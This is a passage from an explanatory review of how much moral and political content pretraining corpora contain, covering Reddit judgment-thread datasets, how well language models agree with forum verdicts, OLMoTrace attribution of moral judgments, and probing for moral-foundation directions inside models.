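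The evidence for the leftward tilt is stronger than the evidence for the total. The models missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in both tests, which would make the tilt look smaller than it is. A check of web addresses also found more documents from left-leaning news outlets than from right-leaning ones in all three corpora that record addresses. This check isn't fully independent of the models, because Ceron and colleagues counted only documents that the models had already labeled left or right. Their list of outlets was also uneven, with 74 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning.

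Political and moral content only partly overlap. A page on tax brackets may favor a party without judging anyone's conduct, and the moral questions in most family quarrels have nothing to do with party politics. The classifier may also have labeled some nonpolitical religious documents as right-leaning, because the prompt gave "traditional values" as a sign of conservative leaning. Christianity was a common subject among the right-leaning documents, and some of these could be sermons with no political message.

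### What eight issues can show

Ceron and colleagues also asked whether models share the views in their training data. For each of eight policy issues, such as environmental protection or restrictive migration policy, they counted the documents that supported it (*S*) and opposed it (*O*), and gave the corpus a score of

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*),

which runs from −1 to 1. They scored the models by asking whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, using many wordings and repeating each question 30 times. Then they correlated the two sets of scores across the eight issues. The average correlation over seven pairings of a model with a dataset was 0.88.

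Eight points are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, so the match may not be as close as it looks. For Falcon2 and RefinedWeb the estimate is also 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia and the Pile it is 0.66, and the interval includes zero, partly because Pythia often failed to give a usable answer. Five of the seven pairings involve versions of Olmo 3, so the average covers only three families of models.

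A deeper problem is that the eight issues mostly measure one thing, left-right leaning. Four are named after left-wing positions, such as expanded social welfare, and four after right-wing ones, such as restrictive financial policy. Any corpus or model that leans left will score above zero on the first four and below zero on the other four.

The published counts show how much this matters. Suppose a model not trained on RefinedWeb leaned left by the same amount on every issue, scoring 0.5 on the left-named ones and −0.5 on the others. Its scores would not reflect which issues draw strong opinions in its training data, but they would still correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.91, slightly higher than Falcon2's actual result.

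The correlation therefore shows that the data and the models both lean left, but it is little evidence of whether a model picks up its view on each issue from the text. Scoring every issue in the same direction would give a better test, since a strong correlation would then require a model to lean furthest left on the issues where its corpus does. Views on law and order hint at such a match, since they are weak in most of the corpora and most of the models. There are also mismatches, such as on migration, where Pythia slightly favors restrictions and the Pile slightly opposes them.

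The scores of the four pretraining corpora are also so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably match another model's data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues point out that their result doesn't establish causation. To do that, researchers would have to change the data and retrain the model.

### No estimate yet for moral content

No published study appears to have used a classifier to estimate how much moral content samples of pretraining data contain, as Ceron and colleagues did for political content. Researchers have mostly applied moral classifiers to social media and news, and audits of pretraining corpora have measured other properties.

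CANDLE, a system that Tuan-Phong Nguyen and colleagues presented in 2023, comes closest to an inventory of norms in C4. It searches the corpus for general statements about the customs of countries, religions and occupations, on subjects such as food, clothing and rituals, and groups those that make the same point. The resulting collection has roughly a million statements, but its size doesn't show how much of C4 is norm-laden, because the system looks only for particular kinds of sentence. It would miss "You should have called your mother", which mentions no country, religion or occupation. Many of the statements it keeps describe habits rather than obligations, such as what people eat for breakfast.

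### How to make a direct estimate

A direct estimate would be fairly simple to make. Researchers would draw 200,000 random passages of about 100 tokens each from a filtered corpus, weighting each part of the corpus by how often it appears in training. Equal-length passages keep document length from affecting the result.

A language model would then label every passage under a written definition. At a true share of 3%, the margin of error from sampling would be

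1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200,000) ≈ 0.0007,

or less than a tenth of a percentage point. Labeling more passages would be pointless, since almost all the remaining uncertainty would come from the model's mistakes.

To measure those mistakes, people would read a random selection of passages from the same sample, some that the model flagged and some that it didn't, without knowing which were which. Let *P* be the share of flagged passages that the readers judge moral, and *M* the share of unflagged ones. The estimate is then

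*π* = *qP* + (1 − *q*)*M*.

The classifier in the earlier example flagged 7.25% of a corpus that was 3% moral. Readers would find that about 33% of the flagged passages and 0.65% of the unflagged ones were moral. If they read 1,000 flagged and 4,000 unflagged passages, they would estimate that 3% of the corpus was moral, give or take 0.3 percentage points. This method doesn't use error rates measured on tweets.

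If people read 5,000 randomly chosen passages without a classifier, the estimate would be 3%, plus or minus 0.5 percentage points. The classifier therefore provides a modest but worthwhile improvement, about the same as doubling the number of passages people read. The classifier would be more useful for breaking the result down. Researchers could sort the passages by WebOrganizer's topics and formats, or by whether a quality filter would keep them, and read extra passages from small groups such as advice forums.

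At least three people should read each passage, and the researchers should publish every label. Others could then see how the share of passages counted as moral changes if one reader's vote is enough, if most must agree, or if thin morality doesn't count. Readers could also mark norms that are stated or assumed without moral judgment, though they would probably agree less about the assumed ones.

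This would take little computing time or money. Ceron and colleagues needed about a day on a single processor to label 100,000 whole documents with their models. They paid an annotator 15 euros an hour. Three readers paid at that rate and taking a minute per judgment could label all 5,000 passages for less than 4,000 euros.

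## Advice forums and Reddit judgment threads

On some websites, people ask for moral judgments, so researchers don't have to search for them as they do in most web text. The best studied of these is r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict from their own lives and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. It has 24 million members, according to Nautilus. Several research teams have built datasets from its threads, and these show what text dense with moral content looks like and how much of it there is.

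### How a thread works

*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) describes how these threads work. A post's title must begin with "AITA" ("Am I the asshole?") or, if the poster is only considering the action, "WIBTA" ("Would I be the asshole?"). The body tells the story, and commenters judge it with one of five labels.

| Label | Who is at fault |
|---|---|
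| YTA ("you're the asshole") | The author |
| NTA ("not the asshole") | The other party |
| ESH ("everyone sucks here") | Both |
| NAH ("no assholes here") | Nobody |
| INFO | Can't tell without more information |

Readers vote the comments up or down. After 18 hours, a bot gives the post the label from the highest-scoring comment as its official verdict, so the verdict can differ from the label most commenters chose.

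The moderators forbid posts about violence, revenge, reproductive autonomy and conflicts with large social groups, so the remaining posts are mostly about everyday disagreements. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) gives the example of someone who posted about saying "Sorry, not interested" to an insurance salesperson and closing the door. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven commenters who gave a verdict sided with the poster.

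Judgment threads put more of a moral judgment in one place than most other kinds of text do. The post describes the situation, in about 400 words on average, and the comments give verdicts and reasons. Commenters often state the rule they are applying, whereas in the story about Priya arriving late at the restaurant, a reader had to infer it from an apology and a shrug. To predict how a comment begins, a model has to predict a verdict from the facts in the post. Disagreement is also informative, because people in the same thread often accept the same facts but weigh them differently.

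### What people ask about

Lourie and colleagues collected 32,766 of these stories from late 2018 and early 2019, with 626,714 judgments, and trained models to predict how the judgments would split. They also took short descriptions of actions from the titles, paired them at random, and asked crowd workers which action was less ethical. In one pair, all five workers thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Models did much better on these simple pairs than on the full stories. Lourie and colleagues concluded that models may struggle more with following a complicated story than with knowing basic norms.

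Nguyen and colleagues, some of whom later built the Mformer classifier, sorted 102,998 posts by subject. A program grouped the posts by vocabulary into 70 clusters, which the researchers named by hand and merged into 47 topics. These topics covered about 94% of the posts. The largest were communication and relationships, and others included roommates, pets, driving and religion. People who read a sample of the posts often thought more than one topic applied, so the researchers described each post by a pair of topics, such as family and money. Of the 1,081 possible pairs, only 33 had no posts, and 396 had at least 50. This variety supports the density argument.

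Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, instead classified posts by the moral question they raised. Three of the researchers read about 400 posts and drew up a list of dilemma types, which they tested and refined to 29; a post could have more than one. Then 1,227 online participants labeled 5,090 posts, and a language model trained on those labels classified 369,161 posts from 2018 to 2021. For posts in which people asked about their own conduct, the researchers also calculated the share of verdicts that blamed the poster, giving more weight to comments with more votes.

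| Type of dilemma | Share of posts | Average share of verdicts blaming the author |
|---|---|---|
| Doing something the other person in a relationship disapproves of | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| Not doing what that person wants or expects | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| Unintended harm | 22.9% | 34.7% |
| Having an inappropriate private feeling | 12.7% | 28.1% |
| Passing judgment on someone | 8.7% | 42.7% |

Cheating (45.3%) and deliberate dishonesty (43.2%) drew the most blame. Passing judgment came third, ahead of intentional harm (39.2%). Many people asked about declining to do what a relative or partner wanted, and they got the least blame.

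The percentages for individual types are less reliable than they look. At least two participants chose the same type for 88.2% of the labeled posts, but each participant chose almost three types per post on average. If three people each picked three of the 29 types at random, at least two of them would share a type about 65% of the time. That rate would be higher if they all favored the common types.

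For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Forbes, Hwang and colleagues gathered about 104,000 one-line situations, many from the titles of Reddit posts, and asked crowd workers to write the rules of thumb that applied, such as that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. The workers wrote 292,000 rules, nearly three per situation, and labeled each one, for instance by how much social pressure people feel to follow it. Most of these rules aren't stated in the situations that prompted them, so the collection gives some idea of how many norms can be implicit in a single sentence. It can't be used to count norms in a corpus, because the situations were chosen to prompt rules and the workers were asked to supply them.

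### Moral words in posts and verdicts

The forum is also a good place to test how often moral dictionaries miss moral text, since nearly every official verdict judges somebody. Nguyen and colleagues looked for words from MFD 2.0, the second version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary, and found none in 5.3% of the posts and 43% of the top-scoring comments. The dictionary did worst on comments about subjects such as phones, roommates and driving, missing more than half, and best on comments about religion, missing 28%.

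The word list missed a comment that condemned an employer for firing a man soon after his parents died. The commenter called this a "dumb business decision" and said the employer should have explained the problems and given the man a chance to improve. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the comment appeals to both fairness and authority without using any word on the list.

The high rate for posts is less impressive than it seems, because a 400-word story needs only one match. Since "mother" and "father" are both on the list, a post about a family quarrel will almost always contain one. Length may explain most of the gap between posts and comments. If each word in a 400-word post had the same independent chance of matching, a miss rate of 5.3% would imply a chance of about 0.7% per word. A 115-word comment with the same density of listed words would have a 43% chance of containing none.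 The dictionary may be detecting only a few scattered listed words in both posts and comments.

Yudkin and colleagues compared their 29 types with scores from the extended dictionary, the eMFD. Questions about dividing things fairly correlated at 0.29 with the fairness score. Lying, revealing secrets, invading privacy and failing to do what a partner expects all correlated below 0.1 with every foundation. A corpus could therefore contain a lot of argument about these subjects with little effect on its dictionary scores.

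### How much text this is

Posts average about 400 words, or roughly 500 tokens. At that length, the 102,998 posts that Nguyen and colleagues sorted would contain about 51 million tokens, or 0.0003% of FineWeb's 15 trillion.

Comments add far more. From the forum's start in 2013 to April 2020, Nguyen and colleagues retrieved 148,691 posts and 18,533,347 comments. If a comment averages 50 tokens, which is only a guess, the total is

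148,691 × 500 + 18,533,347 × 50 ≈ 1.0 billion tokens,

or 0.007% of FineWeb. More than nine tenths of that is comments. Someone reading eight hours a day would need about 17 years to get through it.

The forum has grown since. Yudkin and colleagues extracted 509,230 posts, and a later team found 22,451 from the second half of 2024 alone. No full count to date seems to exist, but a million threads as long as the earlier ones would come to 6.7 billion tokens, or 0.045% of FineWeb. That is probably too high, because Lourie and colleagues checked 625 raw posts by hand and found that 56% were unusable, for example because they were deleted, very short or written by moderators.

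Even a million threads would be a small part of the text in which people discuss how to treat each other. Multiplying WebOrganizer's shares gave an estimate of 0.4% for comment and forum pages about family and relationships. In a corpus the size of FineWeb, that would be 60 billion tokens, about nine times as many as in a million threads. Researchers have studied the forum because its judgments come in an unusually neat format, but its size gives little idea of how much similar discussion the rest of the web contains.

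### Which corpora include it

The forum's size limits how much of it a model could have been trained on, but the actual amount depends on the corpus. Dolma includes a large collection of Reddit posts and comments, and it stores each one as a separate document because models trained that way did better on its builders' tests. A model trained on this collection would therefore be trained on many verdicts without the stories they judge. Some commenters retell the facts, but separating comments from posts still removes much of what makes the genre informative.

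C4 probably contains very little of r/AmItheAsshole. Its blocklist includes the word "asshole", so filtering would have removed any thread page that spelled it out. Other corpora, including the Pile, use Reddit mainly to choose outside pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, so they can reflect those users' tastes without containing their arguments.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) says that language models are extensively trained on Reddit. This is very likely true of the large ones, but few developers publish enough to show how much of this forum they used.

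Reddit data has also become harder to access. The large datasets mostly came from Pushshift, an outside archive of Reddit. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) uses posts collected before Reddit restricted its API in April 2023. In 2024 Reddit licensed its data to Google and OpenAI and told most other crawlers not to collect it. Developers with a license can train on recent threads, while builders of open corpora mostly depend on older copies. A count of judgment threads in an open corpus may therefore be a poor estimate of how many a commercial model released this year was trained on.

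### Whose judgments, and about what

The people who write these threads are unrepresentative of people in general. Yudkin and colleagues report that 44% of Reddit's users are between 18 and 29, and they caution that people outside rich Western countries may face different dilemmas. To see how far the results apply to Americans generally, they asked 510 people, sampled to match the census, to describe a time they worried about being in the wrong. Types of dilemma that were common on the forum were mostly common in the sample too, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 29 types. The correlation for how harshly people judged each type was 0.68.

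Those are averages for whole categories, and agreement on particular cases was lower. When the 1,227 participants judged the 5,090 posts themselves, their verdicts correlated with Reddit's at 0.59. The forum seems to be a fair guide to what Americans argue about, but a less accurate guide to how they would judge a particular dispute.

The forum covers only part of morality. More than 80% of the posts that Yudkin and colleagues analyzed mention an identifiable relationship, such as a mother, a boyfriend or a manager. Families and weddings are common topics. The moderators' rules exclude abortion and most political conflict, and Nguyen and colleagues found no topic for the medical dilemmas common in television dramas. Training a model only on this forum would therefore give it a lot of information about personal obligations, such as who should pay for a bridesmaid's dress, but very little about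 what companies owe their customers or states owe their prisoners.

Clear cases are also scarce. People rarely ask strangers whether it was wrong to rob a neighbor, because they already know. This is a strong form of the reporting bias that Gordon and Van Durme described, since people bring the forum cases they are unsure about. Commenters mention settled rules when explaining a verdict, but they mostly leave the basic prohibitions unstated.

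Commenters hear only the poster's side and can't check it. A poster who leaves out an insult, or remembers it as a joke, will get a verdict on a different event from the one that happened. Posters also edit their posts after reading the replies, sometimes in ways that reveal the verdict, so Lourie and colleagues used copies of the original text that a bot had saved.

Perhaps partly for these reasons, most verdicts favor the poster. In a held-out part of the *Scruples* data, 54.4% of individual judgments put the other party at fault and 29.8% the poster. Nguyen and colleagues found an official verdict of "not the asshole" on 65% of posts from 2018 and 55% from 2019. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found the same verdict on 76.4% of 10,826 posts from late 2022 and early 2023, while 17% went against the poster. The three teams selected posts differently, so the figures don't establish a trend. But a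 model trained on any of these collections could learn that the person telling the story is usually in the right, which is a poor assumption for a system that gives advice.

### Do models agree with the forum?

If models pick up moral judgment from text like this, they should predict the verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave their 10,826 posts to seven models and asked for one of the five labels. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, to measure how well the models agreed with the verdicts. GPT-4 did best, with 0.34. PaLM 2, Claude Haiku and GPT-3.5 scored between 0.16 and 0.21. Three small open models scored at or below chance, including Llama 2 7B, which blamed the post's author in 79.2% of cases.

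These results are hard to interpret because the verdicts are lopsided. Alpha equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed rate of disagreement and *D*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. From the published shares of each label, *D*ₑ for GPT-4 and the forum is about 0.40, so an alpha of 0.34 implies that they disagreed on about 27% of posts and agreed on roughly 73%. A program that always answered "not the asshole" would have matched the forum on 76.4%. GPT-4 therefore matched the forum no more often than a fixed answer would, although its verdicts were related to the forum's, since alpha would otherwise have been near zero.

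All seven models are now several generations old. In a second study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested newer models, though still not current ones. They used 2,939 posts from early 2025 and measured how stable the models' verdicts were, rather than how often they matched the forum's. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B agreed with one another on 70.8% of posts on average. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the question unchanged. Retelling the story in the third person, without the forum's jargon, altered 27.3%.

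The form of the request mattered even more. On a sample balanced across verdicts, the models blamed the author alone in 38.2% of cases when asked for a label. When they were given the story without instructions, that fell to 9.2%, and they tended to offer sympathy and practical advice. So a model may have learned how the forum judges people and still not judge that way unless the prompt calls for it. This could well be because later training teaches models to be supportive. In a smaller test with 250 forum posts, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found that adding an unrelated emotional anecdote, such as one about a foul smell, could also substantially shift the probabilities of verdicts.

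Russo and colleagues studied how commenters' opinions split, not just which label won. For each of 1,618 dilemmas, they compared the share of commenters who found the poster's conduct acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that found it acceptable. The average gap was 25 percentage points for the best GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. The gap was small when nearly all commenters agreed, but on the most divisive cases it was about 34 points for GPT models, because they tended to give the same answer every time.

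The models' explanations were also narrower. The ten values that models mentioned most often, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. If the models were trained on threads like these, their answers left out much of the variety in people's reasons.

### Agreement after reading the threads

A model might match the forum because it has memorized particular threads. Sachdeva and van Nuenen tried to prevent this by choosing posts written after their models' training data ended, where developers had disclosed the dates. Russo and colleagues also used recent posts, from the second half of 2024, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them to remove the forum's style. They then asked the same model three times whether each rewritten post seemed to come from r/AmItheAsshole, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged.

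The low figure suggests that the model can recognize the genre from the plot. The model may also just tend to answer yes, and a test on dilemmas from other sources would have helped distinguish these explanations. Either way, the filter left the cases least like the rest of the forum.

Testing a model on recent posts rules out simple memorization but not familiarity with the forum. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of older threads may have learned that commenters usually side with people who refuse to lend money to relatives, and apply that to a new post. This familiarity makes it harder to tell whether the model reasons well about ethics, but it is close to what the density argument is about. The harder test of that argument is whether what a model learned from these threads carries over to different kinds of dilemmas from people who don't use Reddit.

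### Radio panels, advice columns and religious questions

A Danish radio program comes close to providing that test. Listeners to *Sara og Monopolet*, on air since 2003, send in dilemmas for a panel, usually of three guests, to discuss. In one, a woman's new partner keeps seeing his former girlfriend and mentions it only when asked. For *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) transcribed 347 episodes and extracted 3,023 dilemmas with the panel's suggestions. The discussions exist mainly as audio, so they are less likely to be in models' training data.

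The panel gives advice, while the Reddit forum assigns blame. On average, the guests recommended between six and seven courses of action per dilemma and advised against one or two. Kostiuk and colleagues used language models to match this advice with suggestions from six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small model, agreed with the panel most, and models matched the panel better on quarrels with neighbors and housemates than on some other subjects. The panel is an imperfect standard because its guests are often celebrities who may avoid controversial opinions on air, and the producers pick dilemmas partly to entertain. Still, the result gives no evidence that the most capable models automatically best match a particular country's norms.

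Newspaper advice columns resemble the radio program more than the forum. One writer answers each letter, usually at length and after an editor has chosen it. Readers' disagreement appears only in comments, if at all. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes et al.) takes some of its situations from the American column "Dear Abby". The columns give a model fewer opinions per problem than a Reddit thread does, but they explain those opinions more fully.

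On religious question-and-answer pages, a person asks whether a practice is allowed, such as taking out a mortgage with interest, and a scholar or priest answers from scripture or legal tradition. These pages often state the rule, its source and its exceptions, so they may be some of the most explicit normative text on the web. They also cover duties that rarely come up on a Reddit forum, such as fasting and prayer.

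No published count of either genre seems to exist. In the corpus that Wettig and colleagues labeled, 0.8% is Q&A forums and 4.8% is about religion. If the two are independent, religious Q&A makes up about 0.04%, or around 6 billion tokens in a corpus the size of FineWeb. That is nearly as many tokens as a million Reddit judgment threads contain. The true figure could easily be a few times higher or lower, because people may ask about religion more or less often than about other subjects, and the Q&A forum label may not cover sites where only an expert replies.

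## Tracing models' moral judgments back to training text

Counting the moral text in a corpus doesn't show which of it a model draws on when it judges a case. Some researchers start from the model's answer and search its training data for the same wording. Others look for moral categories in the model's internal workings. Searching requires the full training data, which very few developers release, while studying a model's internal workings requires only downloadable weights.

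### How OLMoTrace works

The main tool for the search is OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its open OLMo models. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in a few seconds (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

It relies on infini-gram, a search engine introduced in *Infini-gram* (2024), which uses an index called a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given point in a text to its end. The index lists all the suffixes in a corpus in alphabetical order, which puts every occurrence of a phrase in one place. If the whole corpus were "he lied and she lied too", the list would be:

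- and she lied too
- he lied and she lied too
- lied and she lied too
- lied too
- she lied too
- too

A search for "lied because" ends between the third and fourth entries. Neither begins with the full phrase, but one of the two neighbors always matches as much of the phrase's opening as any entry in the list, in this case the word "lied". A single search therefore finds the longest match from a given starting point. Each step halves the remaining list, so a search through trillions of tokens takes about 40 steps.

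OLMoTrace processes a response in five stages:

1. It finds the longest match from each token onward and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. Matches can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps only the most unusual matches, at most one for every 20 tokens of the response. To estimate how unusual a match is, it multiplies the frequencies of the match's tokens in the training data, which favors long phrases with rare words.
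3. It retrieves up to ten passages for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search-engine score that rewards a document for containing the rarer words of a query. The query is the user's prompt plus the model's response.

Even the top-ranked document is often off topic. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the results for 98 conversations, it judged the first document relevant in 63.3% of cases.

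### Tracing 26,382 moral judgments

In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025, since revised), Farid, Lin and colleagues applied this method to moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B. They gave the model cases from four collections, including ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios with human verdicts, and asked it to reason step by step and decide whether an action was permissible. They traced 26,382 of its English responses.

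More than 90% of the retrieved documents came from DCLM, the general web crawl in the model's pretraining data, and the rest included academic papers and Wikipedia. About 3.1% of the tokens in the responses matched the retrieved text word for word, and the overlap was almost identical for right and wrong answers. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's step-by-step reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its final decision. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalizes from varied text rather than simply reproducing memorized judgments.

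The conclusion is plausible, but the 3.1% figure is weak support for it. The figure depends heavily on which matches the software keeps. If any match counted, the overlap would be close to 100%, because every common word in a response appears somewhere in 4.6 trillion tokens. Farid and colleagues also call the figure a "span density". If it counts matches per token, as OLMoTrace's limit does, the share of matching text would be several times higher, because most matches contain several tokens.

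The lack of matches in the final decision is not very informative either, since a decision is presumably only a word or two long. The similar overlap for right and wrong answers is better evidence, because a model that got its answers right by copying should copy more when it is right. However, the limit on matches would keep any such difference small.

Exact matching also misses similar judgments expressed in different words, such as "You shouldn't have lied to your mother" and "deceiving his mum was wrong." *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows that renaming the variables in a code snippet broke the long matches into short ones that many documents shared, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first. Low overlap could therefore mean that a model closely paraphrased particular documents or that it generalized.

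### Which pages matched

The matches were spread across many blogs, debate forums, online textbooks and counseling sites, rather than concentrated in a few standard works on moral theory. This fits the idea that models pick up moral reasoning from the ordinary web. But of the pages that matched English responses most often, the majority were explicitly about ethics. They included a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making, an online debate about utilitarianism, a pastor's post comparing abortion with the Holocaust, and an essay on consequentialism from the forum LessWrong.

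Tracing by exact wording probably favors essays and debates, because a model that has to explain its moral reasoning will write like people who explain theirs. A story like the one about Priya arriving late could have helped teach the model when to apologize, but tracing can miss it if it shares no distinctive phrase with the model's answer. Keyword counts have the same weakness.

Duplicates also distort the ranking. Two of the ten most-matched English addresses appear to host the same article on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, with 7,280 matches each. Two others are a post on the pastor's blog and the archive page for the month it appeared, with 8,159 each.

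Many matches had nothing to do with morality. Some repeated the wording of the prompt, and others were stock phrases such as "Step 1:". For Chinese responses, the most-matched pages included an article about a restaurant's design and two about the video-game industry.

### Why the largest corpus supplies most of the matches

Of the documents retrieved for English responses, 96.4% came from pretraining, 0.8% from mid-training, a shorter phase on selected text, and 2.8% from post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions. Pretraining supplies nearly all of the text, so it would supply most of the matches for any subject. If a phrase were equally likely to occur anywhere in the training data, each stage's share of matches would equal its share of the text. The 96.4% figure alone therefore doesn't show that the model's moral judgments come almost entirely from pretraining.

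Liu and colleagues published the size of each stage for the instruction-following version of OLMo-2-32B, which allows a comparison.

| Training stage | Share of training tokens | Share of retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Mid-training | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Post-training | 0.03% | 2.8% |

Pretraining supplied slightly less than its share of tokens would predict, while post-training supplied about 80 times as much as its share would predict. When measured by share of documents, the figure for post-training is still about 50 times. Farid and colleagues suggest this is likely because data from the later stages contains structured explanations that resemble the model's own. The model may have learned its style of explanation from that data and its moral knowledge elsewhere.

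The 90% from the web crawl may likewise reflect the makeup of the pretraining data, since DCLM accounts for the vast majority of it. Tracing the model's answers about cooking or car repair would provide a baseline. If those answers matched the web crawl equally often, the 90% figure would not be specific to morality.

### Matches are not causes

Both teams warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the model's answer. A model might write "two wrongs don't make a right" after seeing it in thousands of documents, and removing the one OLMoTrace displays would change nothing. A document that shaped the answer might also share no unusual phrase with it.

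Influence functions address causation more directly by estimating how a model's predictions would change if developers retrained it without a particular training example. Liu and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens, though other researchers have developed approximations for large models. These approximations still need checking. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that earlier studies of pretraining data did not explicitly verify that high-scoring examples had the property in question. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view. As with the correlation between political text and models' opinions, the most direct test is to change the data and retrain the model.

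### Differences among languages

Farid and colleagues also traced 6,072 Chinese responses and a smaller set in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The web crawl supplied 72% to 78% of the documents for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, about 51% for Chinese and 18% for Russian. More of the documents for Chinese came from StarCoder, a collection of computer code, and more of those for Russian came from mid-training and post-training data. Overlap was low in every language, from about 1.8% in Hindi to 3.9% in Russian.

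Most retrieved pages with a known address were in the same language as the response, with 97% matching for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. The overall match was even closer for Arabic, Hindi and Russian, but most of the ten pages retrieved most often for Arabic and Hindi were in English. Documents retrieved for other languages were also much less relevant than those for English.

OLMo-2 is mainly an English model, so these results may reflect its limited data in other languages more than how multilingual models learn morality. They still suggest that a single moral share for a whole corpus could hide large differences between languages in what supports a model's answers. On cases that native speakers of each language had judged, the 13 models in the study averaged an F1 of 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

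### Moral foundations inside base models

Another way to study what models learn from pretraining text is to examine base models, which have been pretrained but not instruction-trained. An early study, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), compared moral scores extracted from BERT with people's answers about what one should and shouldn't do. BERT appeared to distinguish good actions from bad ones, although nobody had explicitly trained it to.

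Later researchers have looked for particular moral categories inside models. Each layer of a model represents the text it processes as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for scenarios that violate care tend to lie in one direction from the points for other scenarios, the model in some sense represents care.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in seven base models and their instruction-trained versions. For each foundation, they averaged the representations of about 200 scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, such as breaches of social convention. They then used these directions to score comments from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus.

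All five foundations were separable in all seven base models, though often only modestly. The reported AUC was above 0.55 in every case, where 0.5 is guessing, but the researchers used the layer with the clearest separation each time, which inflates the results. Adding a foundation's direction to a model's internal state also shifted the model's answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation.

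These distinctions existed before instruction training, which changed their strength. Instruction training made the care foundation easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B but made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that the structure emerges from predicting ordinary text.

This suggests that pretraining data contains enough moral material for a model to learn broad categories without labels, though it doesn't show how much is needed. The clearest separation was for purity in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, even though purity was rare in the Reddit comments that people had labeled. Purity may be more common in pretraining data, which includes plenty of religious text, but how often a foundation appears in text is probably a poor guide to how clearly a model represents it.

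### An explanation that a count could test

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied how the moral foundations relate to one another inside three small OLMo models. For each of six foundations (the usual five plus liberty), a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, learned to separate 32 moral sentences from matching neutral ones. Each probe defines a direction, and the cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

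The average similarity among the six foundations was 0.26 in the main model, compared with 0.013 among six non-moral properties such as tense and grammatical number. The foundations are therefore distinct but have something in common. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that this might be emotional charge instead of morality, since moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged.

The structure formed early in training, with the probes' average accuracy rising from 51% (about chance) before training to 97% after 5,000 steps. This is some evidence for Pope's view that models learn about values early, although telling a moral sentence from a neutral one is much simpler than understanding what people value.

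Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty should form one group and loyalty, authority and purity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this grouping. The most consistent pattern was that care and purity clustered together in 10 of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to "corpus statistics", reasoning that both concern protecting something vulnerable.

This explanation is a guess, because Reblitz-Richardson didn't count anything in the corpus. The failure to find the predicted groups also isn't strong evidence against them. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the test couldn't have produced a *p*-value below 0.10.

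OLMo's training data is public, so researchers could test the explanation directly. They could use a classifier to estimate how often each of the 15 pairs of the six foundations appears together in a passage, then compare those rates with the pairs' similarities in the model. In one middle layer, the similarity is 0.33 for loyalty and authority but only 0.19 for care and authority. If the corpus explains the structure, loyalty and authority should probably appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and by a wider margin than care and authority do. Using a dictionary instead of a classifier would be risky, because a word listed under the wrong foundation could create a spurious link between two foundations.

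### Moral content or the word "morally"?

A direction or component that responds to moral sentences may be responding to their moral content, to any judgment by a norm, or to a cue word such as "morally". In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested these three possibilities in 14 models.

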